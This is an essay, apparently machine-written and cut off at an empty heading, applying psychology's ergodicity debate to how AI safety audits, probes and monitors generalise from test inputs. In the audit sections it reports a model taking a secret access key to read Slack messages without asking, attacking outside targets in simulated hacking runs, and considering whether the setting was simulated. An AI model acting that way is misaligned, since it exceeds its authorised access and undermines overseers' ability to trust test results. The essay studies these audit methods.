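# Should audits of language models study single inputs? The non-ergodicity argument from psychology

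## What idiographic research is, and what an audit of a language model measures

An audit of a language model is any systematic check of the model's behaviour or internal workings used to support a claim about its safety. Auditors usually collect a set of test inputs, run the model on them, and report a figure for the whole set. Idiographic research instead aims to describe an individual case in its own right. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about when they need it, because a figure computed across many people can fail to describe any one of them. A newer question is whether figures computed across many inputs have the same weakness.

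Suppose an audit finds that a model misbehaves on 2% of test inputs, and a user wants to know whether it is misbehaving in their current conversation. Every input might carry the same 2% risk, or the model might always fail on one input in fifty and never on the others. In both cases, a user who knows only that the conversation resembles the test inputs should put the chance of misbehavior at 2%. But the user cannot tell from that figure whether this conversation carries a small risk, is certain to go wrong, or is safe.

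Published figures resemble the invented one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's new model, reports a 3.0% rate of unwanted outcomes in simulated workplaces, where the model handled email, web browsing and sales software under the instructions that users get by default. The rate was 4.5% for data leaks and 0.0% for destructive actions. OpenAI designed these tasks to be adversarial, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, so the 3.0% does not estimate how often an ordinary user meets such an outcome.

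For some purposes, the overall figure is the right measure. Lundh (2023), in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, grants that any question of the form "how common is…?" calls for research on populations, and finds it hard to imagine an alternative. Phan, Modersitzki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond nomothetics and idiographics*, give the example of a health insurer that wants to know whether a new treatment for back pain will reduce early retirements. The insurer doesn't need to know whether the treatment works equally well for each client, because its costs depend on the average effect. Similarly, a company choosing between two versions of a model can compare their overall rates. On the workplace tests, the older GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 8.0% and Astra had a rate of 3.0%, and the company doesn't need to know which inputs went wrong to make that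 comparison.

### From Windelband to Allport

The German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband introduced the terms "nomothetic" and "idiographic" in 1894, in an address as rector of the University of Strasbourg. Scholars of the time divided the sciences into natural sciences and humanities. Windelband disliked this division, partly because he thought psychology shared its subject with the humanities and its methods with the natural sciences (Lundh, 2015, *The Person as a Focus for Research*). He proposed sorting the sciences by the kind of knowledge they seek. Nomothetic sciences (from the Greek *nomos*, law) look for general laws. Idiographic sciences (from *idios*, one's own) try to describe a particular event that happened once, as a historian does with a war or a reign.

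The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Wilhelm Windelband* emphasises that the distinction concerns the goal of an inquiry and not its object, so a researcher can approach the same thing in both ways. Biology was one of Windelband's examples. A biologist who describes the enduring types of living things does nomothetic work, while one who traces the evolution of life on Earth, a sequence that occurred only once, does idiographic work. Windelband also thought the two were inseparable, because a historian needs general notions from the nomothetic sciences of how things happen to explain a single event. He counted psychology among those sciences, although he doubted that the psychology of his day would contribute much to the understanding of real human lives.

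In 1911 William Stern, a founder of the psychology of individual differences, pictured the field as a grid with persons along one side and attributes along the other. Nomothetic research followed one attribute, or the correlation between two, across many persons, while idiographic research followed many attributes in a single person. Stern insisted that these were two standpoints on the same subject matter, and that a researcher might need both in the same study. But his grid also changed the meaning of "idiographic" from the study of individual events to the study of individual persons, and the word has mostly kept that meaning since.

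*Looking Back* (Robinson, 2012) traces how the terms reached American psychology. James Tufts, who had translated Windelband's history of philosophy, reviewed the address for an American journal in 1895. Four years later Hugo Münsterberg, a German psychologist at Harvard, attacked the distinction, arguing that natural scientists also study single events and that scholars in the humanities also generalise. Münsterberg's student Gordon Allport made the terms popular with his 1937 textbook. Allport had helped to found the trait approach to personality, which measures many people on the same scales, and he called that approach nomothetic. He felt that it left out how the parts of one person's personality fit together, and he called the study of this "idiographic".

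Allport wanted to do more than describe individuals. He held that each person's behaviour is "lawful in its own right", and that someone who knows a close friend well can often predict what the friend will do without a general theory of human nature. His best-known case study used 172 letters by a woman he called Jenny. Thirty-nine judges listed what they took to be her essential characteristics, and the letters were analysed statistically for themes that tended to occur together. Allport concluded that a few central dispositions ran through her life, including jealousy over her son and scrupulousness about money. By Windelband's standard, a search for regularities is nomothetic even within one life. Allport seems to have felt this difficulty, as Lundh notes, and in later work he used the word "morphogenetic" instead. By then the two labels had become names for camps. The title of a 1953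 review article asked whether the science of personality was nomothetic or idiographic, and Hans Eysenck answered "Nomothetic!" in the title of his reply.

### Several meanings of one word

"Idiographic" has come to mean many things, including case studies, interviews, the analysis of change within a person over time, and experiments on one subject. Phan and colleagues separate these uses with two questions. The first is whether the study is about a person or a population. The second is whether the researcher seeks no generalisation, a regularity that holds within that one person or population, or a regularity that holds across people or populations. The answers combine into six kinds of research.

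| The study is about | No generalisation | A regularity within the one case | A regularity from case to case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | A portrait of one individual, such as Jenny | The situations that lower one employee's well-being | Pavlov's work on conditioning, dog by dog |
| A population | An ethnography of one people | The structure of personality traits among Germans | A comparison of that structure across cultures |

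In a hypothetical example, an employee named Maria records how she feels after each working day for three months, along with her sleep, meals and job stresses. The records show that time pressure lowers her well-being, and does so more on days when she skips lunch. This finding generalises from the sampled days to the rest of Maria's days, but not to her colleagues. Most research that personality psychologists now call idiographic is of this kind.

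"Nomothetic" is also ambiguous. Many early experimenters, including Pavlov, studied their subjects one at a time and proposed a general law only if every subject showed the same pattern. Robinson calls this the Wundtian approach, after the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt. The Galtonian approach, named after Francis Galton, pools the subjects and compares group averages, and it became psychology's standard method after the Second World War. Windelband's word for a law was *allgemein*, common to all, which fits Wundt's procedure better than Galton's. When a researcher finds an exception to a Wundtian law, they must revise the law or narrow the conditions under which it holds. A group average can conceal such exceptions, and it applies to each member of the group only under strict conditions, called ergodicity.

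For audits, it is useful to define "idiographic" broadly, as aimed at describing an individual case in its own right, whether or not the description includes regularities within that case. "Nomothetic" then covers general statements that hold across many cases. We still need to ask whether each such statement applies to every case or only to their average.

### How a language model produces text

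A language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The input is all the text the model receives at one time: the instructions from the company that runs it, the earlier conversation, any documents or search results, and the latest message. The input grows with each message, so the model receives a user's tenth message in a new input that also contains the previous nine.

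The model processes an input in a forward pass, one run of arithmetic through a stack of layers. Two sorts of numbers take part in it. The weights are the numbers that training adjusted, often many billions of them, and they stay fixed while people use the model: every user of a given version gets the same weights. The activations are the intermediate results that the layers compute along the way, and these change with the input. At the end of the pass the model has a score *z* for each token in its vocabulary, and it turns the scores into probabilities:

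p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T)

Here p(i) is the probability that token *i* comes next, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 draws. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and some can operate tools such as a web browser. The reasoning and the tool results become part of the text that later passes take as input.

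Because of the random draws, the same input can lead to different outputs. Given one borderline request a hundred times, a model might refuse ninety-seven times and comply three times. So each input *x* has its own probability of misbehaviour, m(x), which is the combined probability of all the outputs to *x* that an auditor would count as misbehaviour. An audit with *n* test inputs estimates the mean:

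M = [m(x₁) + m(x₂) + … + m(xₙ)] / n

M equals 2% if m(x) is 0.02 for every input, and also if m(x) is 1 for one input in fifty and 0 for the rest. An auditor can distinguish these cases by running the same inputs many times, but not from the failure count alone after running each input once.

In this notation, the input takes the place that the person has in psychology. This choice is disputed, because a single set of weights produces every output, so one could equally call the model the individual.

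### What auditors claim

The simplest audit claim is a score from an evaluation. An evaluation has a set of tasks, a rule or grader that marks each output, and a number that summarises the marks, such as OpenAI's 3.0%. Sometimes the summary is a phrase instead. Anthropic, another developer, describes its model Mythos 5.1 as "a slight regression" on overall misaligned behaviour in an automated audit, compared with a model it had tested earlier. In Phan and colleagues' terms, a score is about a population of inputs, and the auditor generalises from the sample to that population. The claim is vague if the auditor describes the population vaguely.

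An internal monitor gives a reading for a single conversation. A common design is the probe, a small classifier that scores the model's activations for a property such as deception. In the simplest version, the probe multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the products and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. If a deception probe returns 0.93 on a conversation and its alarm threshold is 0.90, the operator concludes that the model is probably deceiving the user in that conversation. But the coefficients and the threshold come from a dataset of other conversations that people have already labelled.

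Other monitors read text instead of activations. OpenAI's production monitor is a language model that inspects Astra's inputs, chain of thought and actions. OpenAI also had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged 34 of the results as serious. In one of these, a user had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra, without asking, took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The flag on that task is a claim about a single case, whereas the count of 34 is a statistic about the whole set of tasks.

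The most ambitious claims concern dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "our most aligned" and cites a test with very hard or impossible tasks as part of the evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. The system card cautions that the test involved two planted targets during unusually difficult hacking challenges, and that the result cannot show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

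The UK government's AI Security Institute did find such failures when it tested Astra on a different set of simulated hacking challenges, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the setting might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected its behavior.

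Phan and colleagues discuss the claim that people need to believe in a just world, which could refer to everyone, everyone of some identifiable kind, most people, some people, or only the average person. "Astra stays within its authorised scope" is ambiguous in the same way about inputs. The institute's 60 runs refute the claim that Astra does so on every input, including simulated ones. The claim could still be true of most inputs, and the drop from 60 to 2 suggests that it would come closer to holding without exception if it were restricted to inputs with explicit limits.

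## When a group statistic describes an individual

The conditions under which a group average also describes each member come from physics. To learn how a gas behaves, a physicist could follow one molecule for a long time or average over all the molecules at one moment. The second calculation is much easier, and it gives the same answer if every molecule passes through the same states equally often in the long run. Molenaar and Ram (2009), in *Advances in Dynamic Factor Analysis of Psychological Processes*, compare this to psychology's standard methods, in which a researcher who pools many people's scores treats the people as exchangeable, "like atoms in a homogeneous gas". Peter Molenaar, a psychologist at Pennsylvania State University, has argued since 2004 that people are almost never exchangeable.

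### The ergodic condition

Let xᵢ(t) be a measurement on person *i* at time *t*, such as an anxiety rating. The ensemble average covers everyone at one time:

E(t) = [x₁(t) + x₂(t) + … + x_N(t)] / N, as N grows without limit

The time average covers one person at all times:

A(i) = [xᵢ(1) + xᵢ(2) + … + xᵢ(T)] / T, as T grows without limit

The process is ergodic in its mean if the two agree:

A(i) = E(t) for every person *i* and every time *t*

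The group average must stay constant over time, because the left side does not depend on the time. Everyone must also have the same long-run average, because the right side does not depend on the person. (Mathematicians allow exceptions that have probability zero.) For the process to be fully ergodic, the equality must also hold for other quantities computed from it. The average of the squared scores is used to calculate the variance. The average of the product of two variables is used to calculate their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together.

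People in an ergodic population can still differ on any given day. One may be anxious on Monday and another calm, as long as over the years both have the same proportions of anxious and calm days, in the same sort of order.

George Birkhoff proved the central theorem about such averages in 1931. In *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, Molenaar (2015) draws two requirements from it for processes with normally distributed values. The first, stationarity, requires a constant mean, no cycles, and a correlation between two moments that depends only on how far apart they are. The second, homogeneity, requires every person to follow the same dynamic model with the same parameters.

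Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, illustrate a failure of stationarity with students who are learning to differentiate in a mathematics class. The students are probably more frustrated at the start than after they have mastered the technique. Suppose that every student's frustration falls steadily from 8 to 2 over the course. The students are homogeneous, but the class average in the first week is 8, while each student's average over the course is 5.

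Their example for homogeneity comes from a 1993 study of schoolchildren. Most of the children did better after putting in more effort, and felt more in control after doing better. But some responded to feeling in control by working harder, and others by relaxing. A teacher who wanted to raise effort would have to treat the two groups differently, and a class average would describe neither.

Whether a process counts as stationary also depends on how long it is observed and how often it is measured. Few psychological processes stay the same over a lifetime, as Hamaker and Schuurman note, but some are roughly stationary for a few weeks. A process that looks steady in weekly measurements may show trends or cycles in hourly ones.

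### Molenaar's argument and its target

Molenaar made his case in a 2004 paper that he called a manifesto. In a later restatement he uses the psychologist Raymond Cattell's data box, which has people along one edge, variables along another and occasions along the third. Statistics from a slice with many people on one occasion describe variation between people, while statistics from a slice with one person on many occasions describe variation within that person.

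Nearly all of psychology's standard techniques, from the analysis of variance to cluster analysis, use the first slice. But many psychological theories are about what happens inside a person, and therapists and teachers apply the results to individuals. This is safe if the two slices have the same structure, which the ergodic theorems say happens only when the process is stationary and homogeneous. Learning, development, habituation and adaptation all involve change, so they are almost never stationary, and their dynamics also differ from person to person. Molenaar concludes that for such processes "no lawful relations exist" between the results from the two slices. In the manifesto, as Hamaker and Schuurman quote it, he called psychometrics and statistical modelling in psychology "incomplete" because they lacked the scientific study of the individual.

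His main target was factor analysis, the method behind many personality and intelligence tests. A factor model explains the correlations among many questionnaire items by a few unobserved variables, the factors:

y = Λη + ε

Here *y* is the list of a person's answers, *η* is the list of factors, the matrix *Λ* contains the loadings (how strongly each answer depends on each factor), and *ε* is measurement error. If sociable people also tend to be lively and talkative, a researcher may find that one factor, extraversion, accounts for all three answers. Researchers usually estimate the model from a sample in which each person has answered once. According to Molenaar, the same model can describe how one person's answers vary from day to day only if everyone has the same number of factors, the same loadings, the same error variances and the same correlations among the factors, and all of these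 stay constant over time.

These requirements are demanding, and some direct evidence indicates that people do not meet them. *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* (Molenaar and Campbell, 2009) analyses repeated answers from single individuals to a questionnaire about the Big Five personality traits. Lundh cites the result as evidence against ergodicity, because the number of factors differed between people. So the members of a population can differ from one another along five dimensions even if not everyone's moods and behaviour vary along those five.

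*Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Methodology* (Molenaar, 2016) extends the criticism to classical test theory, which treats a test score as a true score plus random error. Test developers usually estimate the size of the error from many people's scores. If they arrive at 3 points, one person's score might still vary by 1 point on repeated testing and another's by 8. Molenaar suspected that the newer item-response theory, which models the probability of each answer, has the same problem, but he knew of no formal proof.

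He wants researchers to reach general knowledge by analysing each person's series of measurements first and only then looking for what the results have in common. Pavlov worked in the same order with his dogs.

### How a covariance splits in two

The two slices of the data box are related by simple algebra. Suppose that *N* people each provide *T* pairs of measurements, *x* and *y*. Let x̄ be the mean of all the *x* values and x̄ᵢ the mean of person *i*'s own values. Each deviation from the overall mean then has two parts:

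xᵢ(t) − x̄ = [xᵢ(t) − x̄ᵢ] + [x̄ᵢ − x̄]

The first part is how far the person is from their own average at that moment, and the second is how far their average is from everyone's. To get the total covariance, one multiplies this expression by the matching one for *y* and averages over all *NT* observations. The multiplication gives four products, two of which combine a within-person part of one variable with a between-person part of the other. These two average to zero, because the between-person part is constant for each person and the within-person deviations add up to zero. What remains is

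total covariance = average covariance within persons + covariance of the persons' means

The same split applies to variances, since a variance is the covariance of a variable with itself.

Hamaker and Schuurman describe a hypothetical study in which everyone becomes less anxious after a drink, although people who drink more are more anxious overall. In a numerical version of this case, three people each record their drinks and anxiety on three evenings. Each person has one evening at their own average for both, one with one drink fewer and anxiety one point higher, and one with one drink more and anxiety one point lower.

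| Person | Average evening (drinks, anxiety) | One drink fewer | One drink more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |
| Ben | (4, 4) | (3, 5) | (5, 3) |
| Carla | (6, 6) | (5, 7) | (7, 5) |

The three averages lie on a rising line, so the correlation between persons is +1. Each person's own evenings lie on a falling line, so the correlation within each person is −1. The split gives the correlation for all nine evenings together:

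| | Variance of drinks | Variance of anxiety | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between persons | 8/3 | 8/3 | +8/3 | +1 |
| Within persons | 2/3 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −1 |
| All nine evenings | 10/3 | 10/3 | +2 | +0.6 |

The +0.6 is a weighted average of the correlation between persons (+1) and the correlation within each person (−1). Differences between persons make up 80% of the variance of both variables, so the pooled correlation is 0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The weights depend on how much these people differ from one another. If their averages were (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5), the pooled correlation would be zero, although each person would still react to a drink in the same way.

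Suppose a large population has equal numbers of Anns, Bens and Carlas, and each person is equally likely to be having any of their three kinds of evening. A survey on a single evening would find a correlation of about +0.6 between drinks and anxiety. It would find the same in an ergodic population where the two have a correlation of +0.6 over time in every person. With one observation per person, a researcher cannot tell these populations apart.

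Ann, Ben and Carla violate only part of one condition. If their evenings continue in the same way, each person's process is stationary, and all three respond identically to a drink. They differ only in their averages, but that is enough to make the process non-ergodic and give the survey's correlation the wrong sign for everyone.

### Simpson's paradox and the ecological fallacy

Non-ergodicity overlaps with an older idea, Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every subgroup disappears or reverses in the combined data. The drinking example is a case of the paradox, with each person as a subgroup. But the paradox can also occur without measurements over time, such as among hospital patients who each receive one treatment and have one outcome, if the better hospital takes the sicker patients. Non-ergodicity also doesn't require a reversal. If two variables had a correlation of 0.7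 between people and 0.4 within each person, every trend would point the same way and the process would still be non-ergodic.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of applying a statistic about groups to the individuals in them. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950 with figures from the 1930 US census. Across states, the share of residents who were foreign-born had a correlation of about −0.53 with the share who were illiterate. Across individuals, being foreign-born had a weak positive correlation with illiteracy, about 0.12. Immigrants were somewhat less likely to be literate, but they tended to settle in states where literacy was high.

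In Robinson's case the groups were states and the individuals were their residents. Molenaar's case replaces the state with a person and the residents with that person's separate occasions. The algebra is the same at both levels, which is why Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, treat the ergodic theorem as a general framework for both Simpson's paradox and the ecological fallacy. But non-ergodicity is a property of a process, Simpson's paradox is a pattern in data, and the ecological fallacy is an error that a careful researcher can avoid even when the process is non-ergodic.

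### How much people differ in practice

The theorem alone does not show how far real people depart from ergodicity. Fisher and colleagues tried to measure this using six existing datasets from the United States and the Netherlands, with many observations per participant. In the first, 43 people with anxiety or depression and 35 healthy people rated their symptoms four times a day for 30 days. The second contained recordings of heart rate and its variation with breathing. The other four contained ratings of positive and negative mood from people with personality disorders, participants in two treatment trials, and members of the Dutch public.

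In each dataset, the researchers calculated the correlation between two variables over time for every person. They then calculated the correlation across people, first using each person's first observation, then each person's second, and so on. In the first dataset this produced 78 correlations within persons and 78 across persons, all from the same participants. The table shows the average of each set, with its standard deviation in brackets.

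| Variables | Within persons | Across persons |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.47 (0.23) | 0.75 (0.07) |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.40 (0.22) | 0.71 (0.08) |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.23 (0.23) | 0.46 (0.11) |
| Heart rate and its variation with breathing | −0.35 (0.22) | −0.39 (0.08) |
| Positive and negative mood, personality disorders | 0.05 (0.23) | 0.01 (0.09) |
| Positive and negative mood, drug trial | −0.33 (0.28) | −0.26 (0.07) |
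| Positive and negative mood, mindfulness trial | −0.58 (0.21) | −0.50 (0.09) |
| Low-arousal moods, Dutch public | −0.46 (0.21) | −0.66 (0.07) |
| High-arousal moods, Dutch public | −0.39 (0.22) | −0.43 (0.08) |

Fisher and colleagues count four of the nine pairs, all about mood, as agreeing on average. The averages for heart rate also look close, but they differed more (−0.18 and −0.39) once the researchers removed each person's carry-over from one moment to the next. The spread was larger within persons for every pair, by a factor of 2.1 to 4. This spread is the standard deviation of the correlations, although the abstract calls it "variance". It measures how much people differ in how two variables go together, not how much anyone's mood swings.

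Individual results could be very far from the group's. Worry and depressed mood had an average correlation of 0.71 across people, but individual correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.89. Lundh points out that fear and avoidance were unrelated in one subgroup, and that a few people were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid. This could matter for treatment because exposure therapy assumes that a person who stops avoiding something will come to fear it less. Fisher and colleagues want researchers to test whether the therapy fails for people whose fear and avoidance are unrelated.

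Some of this spread must be chance, because a correlation estimated from a limited number of observations is imprecise. If everyone's true correlation between worry and depressed mood were 0.40, estimates based on 130 independent observations per person would still have a standard deviation of about 0.07. The observed standard deviation was 0.22, and it hardly changed when the researchers removed the carry-over, so most of the spread in that dataset reflects real differences between people. Chance probably explains more of the spread in the two treatment trials, where participants provided only 30 to 60 observations each.

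The factor of two to four is harder to interpret because it depends on the size of the study. The correlations across persons differ little from one another partly because each combines data from dozens of people, and the same people every time. With four times as many participants, their spread would shrink by about half, but the differences between individuals would remain. The same caution applies to the paper's finding that only 68% of individual correlations fall in a range that should contain 99.7% of them. That range extends three of the group's standard deviations either side of its average. If individual correlations are spread three times as widely, the range covers only one of their standard deviations either side, which contains 68% of a normal distribution.

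The paper also reports that for 14 of the 15 variables, the mean calculated within persons was statistically indistinguishable from the mean calculated across them, with a typical gap of 3%. This is weak evidence for ergodicity, because arithmetic nearly guarantees such agreement. If everyone provides the same number of observations, averaging the persons' means and averaging the occasions' means both give the mean of all the observations. Ergodicity requires each person's mean to equal the group's, which this comparison does not test.

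A similar problem affects the spread of single variables, which was on average 7.85 times larger within persons than for the group. For depressed mood, the standard deviation was 22.0 within persons and 2.8 for the group. The group figure appears to be the spread of the 78-person average from one occasion to the next. An average of 78 people varies about 8.8 (√78) times less than one person does, whether or not those people are alike. The paper's real evidence against homogeneity is therefore its correlations.

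In *Most Psychological Researchers Assume Their Samples Are Ergodic*, Speelman, Parker and colleagues examined a year of articles in three highly cited journals, one each in clinical, educational and cognitive psychology. They searched for statements that apply group results to individuals without checking that this is justified, which they call the "ergodic fallacy", and found them in the vast majority of the papers. As they had predicted, the fallacy was most common in cognitive psychology, where researchers often make claims about mechanisms that all humans share. The finding concerns how researchers write, and an author who assumes without checking that everyone is alike may still be right. Some of these inferences may also need less than full ergodicity.

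### Conditional ergodicity

Fisher and colleagues wrote that group findings generalise to individuals only if the process is ergodic. In their letter to the same journal, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Adolf and Fried accept the data but reject the "only if". Ergodicity guarantees that every statistic agrees between the group and the individual, but a researcher making a particular inference needs only the relevant statistics to agree.

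Adolf and Fried also object to simply dividing processes into ergodic and non-ergodic. They think processes lie on a continuum, and that group and individual results may agree once the researcher has controlled for how people differ or change. They call this conditional equivalence, a term they take from *Toward a unified framework for the study of between-person and within-person structures* (Voelkle, Brose and colleagues, 2014). It is also known as conditional ergodicity.

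In the drinking example, if we subtract each person's averages from their scores, Ann, Ben and Carla all have the same three evenings: (0, 0), (−1, +1) and (+1, −1). The pooled correlation of the adjusted scores is −1, which is correct for each of them. The process is ergodic conditional on the persons' averages. Differences in averages may also explain part of the gap in the first of the six datasets. It combined patients with healthy people, who presumably differ considerably in both worry and depressed mood, and such differences raise the correlation across persons. The gap might be smaller within each group.

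Researchers can condition statistically, by fitting a model that includes the sources of difference, either measured ones, such as a diagnosis, or unobserved ones that the model infers. They can also condition by design. Adolf and Fried's main example is the randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug, so the two groups are similar on average. The difference in outcome then reflects the drug and not the sort of person who takes it. If we assigned an extra drink at random in the population of Anns, Bens and Carlas, average anxiety would fall by one point, which is the effect on every individual. The survey gave the wrong sign for this effect, but the experiment would give the right sign and size with only one observation per person.

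The experiment succeeds here because everyone responds to a drink in the same way. If a drink lowered anxiety by three points in half the population and raised it by one point in the other half, the average would again be a fall of one point, but no one's anxiety would change by that amount. Randomisation corrects for differences in people's starting points but not for differences in how they respond. Adolf and Fried acknowledge this in a parenthesis when they say that a randomised trial allows an interpretation within "(the average) person", and only if the effects are stable over time.

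Conditioning has other limits. Subtracting Ann's average requires observing her on several evenings to learn what it is. A researcher must also know what to condition on, and Adolf and Fried concede that the number of factors, and whether the conclusions remain meaningful, will vary from case to case. At the far end of their continuum, people differ in every parameter, so the researcher has to condition on each person's identity, which means studying one individual at a time. Before that point, partial pooling offers a compromise by combining a person's own data with the group's.

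They add that instability over time deserves as much attention as differences between people. Two variables may be related one way from hour to hour and another way from day to day. A researcher who pools all of a person's measurements would then misdescribe both relationships, even with a long record of that person. Studying individuals separately therefore avoids the assumption of homogeneity across people but not the assumption of stationarity over time.

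### Connecting the levels through a theory

Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, agree with Molenaar that one generally cannot infer a statistical pattern at one level directly from the other. They also argue that the two slices of the data box contain different variables. A survey measure of "depressed mood" compares a person with other people, whereas a diary measure compares the person with themselves on other days, so we should expect different patterns.

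Scientists have learned a great deal about individuals by comparing them with one another. The evidence that smoking causes cancer comes largely from comparisons of smokers with non-smokers, not from long records of individual smokers. Borsboom and Haslbeck explain such successes as indirect inference. A theory of what happens inside a person, together with assumptions about how people differ, often implies patterns both within and between people. If the pattern between people contradicts the theory, researchers can reject or revise it without following anyone over time.

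Typing is a standard example. People who type fast make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, but any one person makes more mistakes when they speed up. Both facts fit a theory in which errors equal a constant plus *b* times the typist's current speed minus *c* times their skill, measured by their usual speed. When one person speeds up, skill stays fixed, and errors rise by *b* for each unit of speed. When we compare two people at their usual speeds, both speed and skill differ, and errors change by *b* − *c* for each unit. If a survey of typists shows that errors fall by 0.5 for each unit of usual speed, then *c* must exceed *b* by 0.5. This rules out the theory that haste causes errors and skill makes no difference, because *c* would then be zero and fast typists would make more mistakes. But the survey alone is not enough to work out *b*, which is what an individual typist would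 want to know.

Most psychological theories are too complicated for such algebra, so Borsboom and Haslbeck recommend writing them as computer models and simulating the data they imply. They use a model of panic disorder in which bodily arousal makes a person feel threatened, which raises arousal further until it becomes a panic attack. Over days and weeks, the simulated person also learns from the attacks. Someone who flees concludes that fleeing prevented a disaster and becomes more vulnerable, while someone who stays may learn that the arousal was harmless. They simulated 500 people for four weeks, with different starting beliefs chosen so that about a fifth would develop the disorder. From the same simulation, they could calculate how arousal and threat follow each other within one person and how symptoms correlate across all 500.

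Data that compare different people can be used to correct a theory about processes within a person, as happened with an earlier version of this model. In its simulations, panic attacks always came with persistent worry and avoidance. But a large survey of the public, which did not follow anyone over time, found that some people have occasional attacks and no other symptoms of the disorder. The modellers therefore added a new component, a person's beliefs about whether they can cope with a threat without escaping.

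Such inference is weaker than direct inference, as Borsboom and Haslbeck acknowledge. A survey can rule out some theories, but it usually leaves several that fit the data equally well and imply different things about an individual. The same is true of averages from experiments. If a treatment raises the recovery rate from 50% to 70%, at least 20% of patients must benefit from it, but it could also prevent anywhere from 0% to 30% of patients from recovering.

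### What survives of Molenaar's claim

Molenaar's 2015 claim that "no lawful relations exist" between the two levels of a non-ergodic process is too strong. The covariance split holds exactly for any data, ergodic or not, so a researcher who knows the total covariance and the covariance of the persons' means can calculate the average covariance within persons. Randomised experiments and formal theories also connect the levels. Molenaar and Ram's earlier wording, that "no a priori relationship exists", is easier to defend, because the levels may agree or disagree and the researcher has to find out which.

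Contrary to his claim, results about individuals do not always have to start from the analysis of individuals. A trial can show the effect on each person if there is good reason to think that people respond alike, as there may be in physiology but not in psychotherapy. Analyzing individuals is still the most direct way to learn how one person's states vary together, and it is hard to see an alternative for questions such as how many factors someone's answers have.

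The central negative claim stands. Without evidence that people are alike in the relevant respect, a researcher can't infer that a pattern across them also holds within each of them, and neither Adolf and Fried nor Borsboom and Haslbeck defend that inference. A larger sample can't supply the missing evidence. If we surveyed a million Anns, Bens and Carlas on one evening instead of a thousand, we would know the correlation of +0.6 more precisely, but we still couldn't tell that the correlation within each person is −1.

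## What plays the part of the person when the subject is a neural network

Molenaar's conditions are about people and the occasions on which researchers measure them, so to apply the conditions to language models, we have to decide what counts as a person and what counts as an occasion. Each model could count as a person, with many models forming the group. A single model could be the person, with its inputs as the occasions. Or each input could count as a person, which an auditor observes repeatedly by sampling several outputs, rewording the text or following the activations from token to token. Each choice is legitimate but suits different audit claims.

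### Models as individuals

Interpretability researchers, who study the internal mechanisms of neural networks, usually examine one model and hope their findings hold for others. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) treats this as a problem of sampling from a population. The individual is a "model instance" with a particular architecture, starting parameters and training data. Nobody has a representative sample of these instances, because companies and laboratories build models for their own commercial and research purposes.

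Trott considers the objection that interpretability is idiographic, so its findings don't need to generalise. He accepts that this would follow if the field were idiographic, but replies that its aims appear to be nomothetic, since researchers hope to find "universal" circuits. Universality would also make the work more tractable. According to a 2020 essay that Trott quotes, researchers would otherwise have to study a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". His reply describes what most researchers want, but someone deciding whether to release a particular model can still study it for its own sake.

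To find out how far very similar models resemble each other, Trott looked at attention heads. At each token, an attention head draws information from that token and earlier ones, in proportions that add up to one. A "1-back" head draws mainly on the token immediately before. If A(i, j) is the share that a head gives to token *j* while processing token *i*, its score on a sentence of *n* tokens is

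R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n−1)] / (n − 1)

Trott computed this score for every head in 36 small research models from the Pythia family. The models came in four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine models of each size that differed only in their random seed. The sentences came from ten English stories, and Trott repeated the measurement at 16 points during training.

The 1-back heads appeared at nearly the same time in all the models, after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. A single curve accounted for 95% of the variance in the strongest head's score, although the heads appeared slightly earlier and became stronger in larger models. Their position was less consistent, and in the smallest models they tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4. Averaging each layer's scores across the copies could therefore show moderately strong heads in both layers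 even if every copy had a strong head in only one.

These models are similar enough to support a general claim about timing, but not about position. Trott deliberately chose an easy case, a simple component in closely related models, and measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output.

A group of models can also change in a way that its members do not. *Artificial Hivemind*, an earlier paper on how similar language models' answers are, tested many models with a request for a metaphor about time. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) compares two wordings of that request, "about time" and "involving time", using 50 responses from each of 15 models. The pooled responses were modestly more diverse with "involving", but the diversity within each model did not shift by that much, so "involving" must have made the models differ more from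 one another. A researcher who saw only the pooled figure might conclude that "involving" makes a model more inventive. The comparison covers only one topic.

Claims about language models in general treat each model as an individual, and so does a safety argument for a new model that relies on tests of an older one. An audit of one named model does not treat models this way, provided that users get the version the auditor tested. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may introduce a new version under the same name without notice.

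### One model as the person

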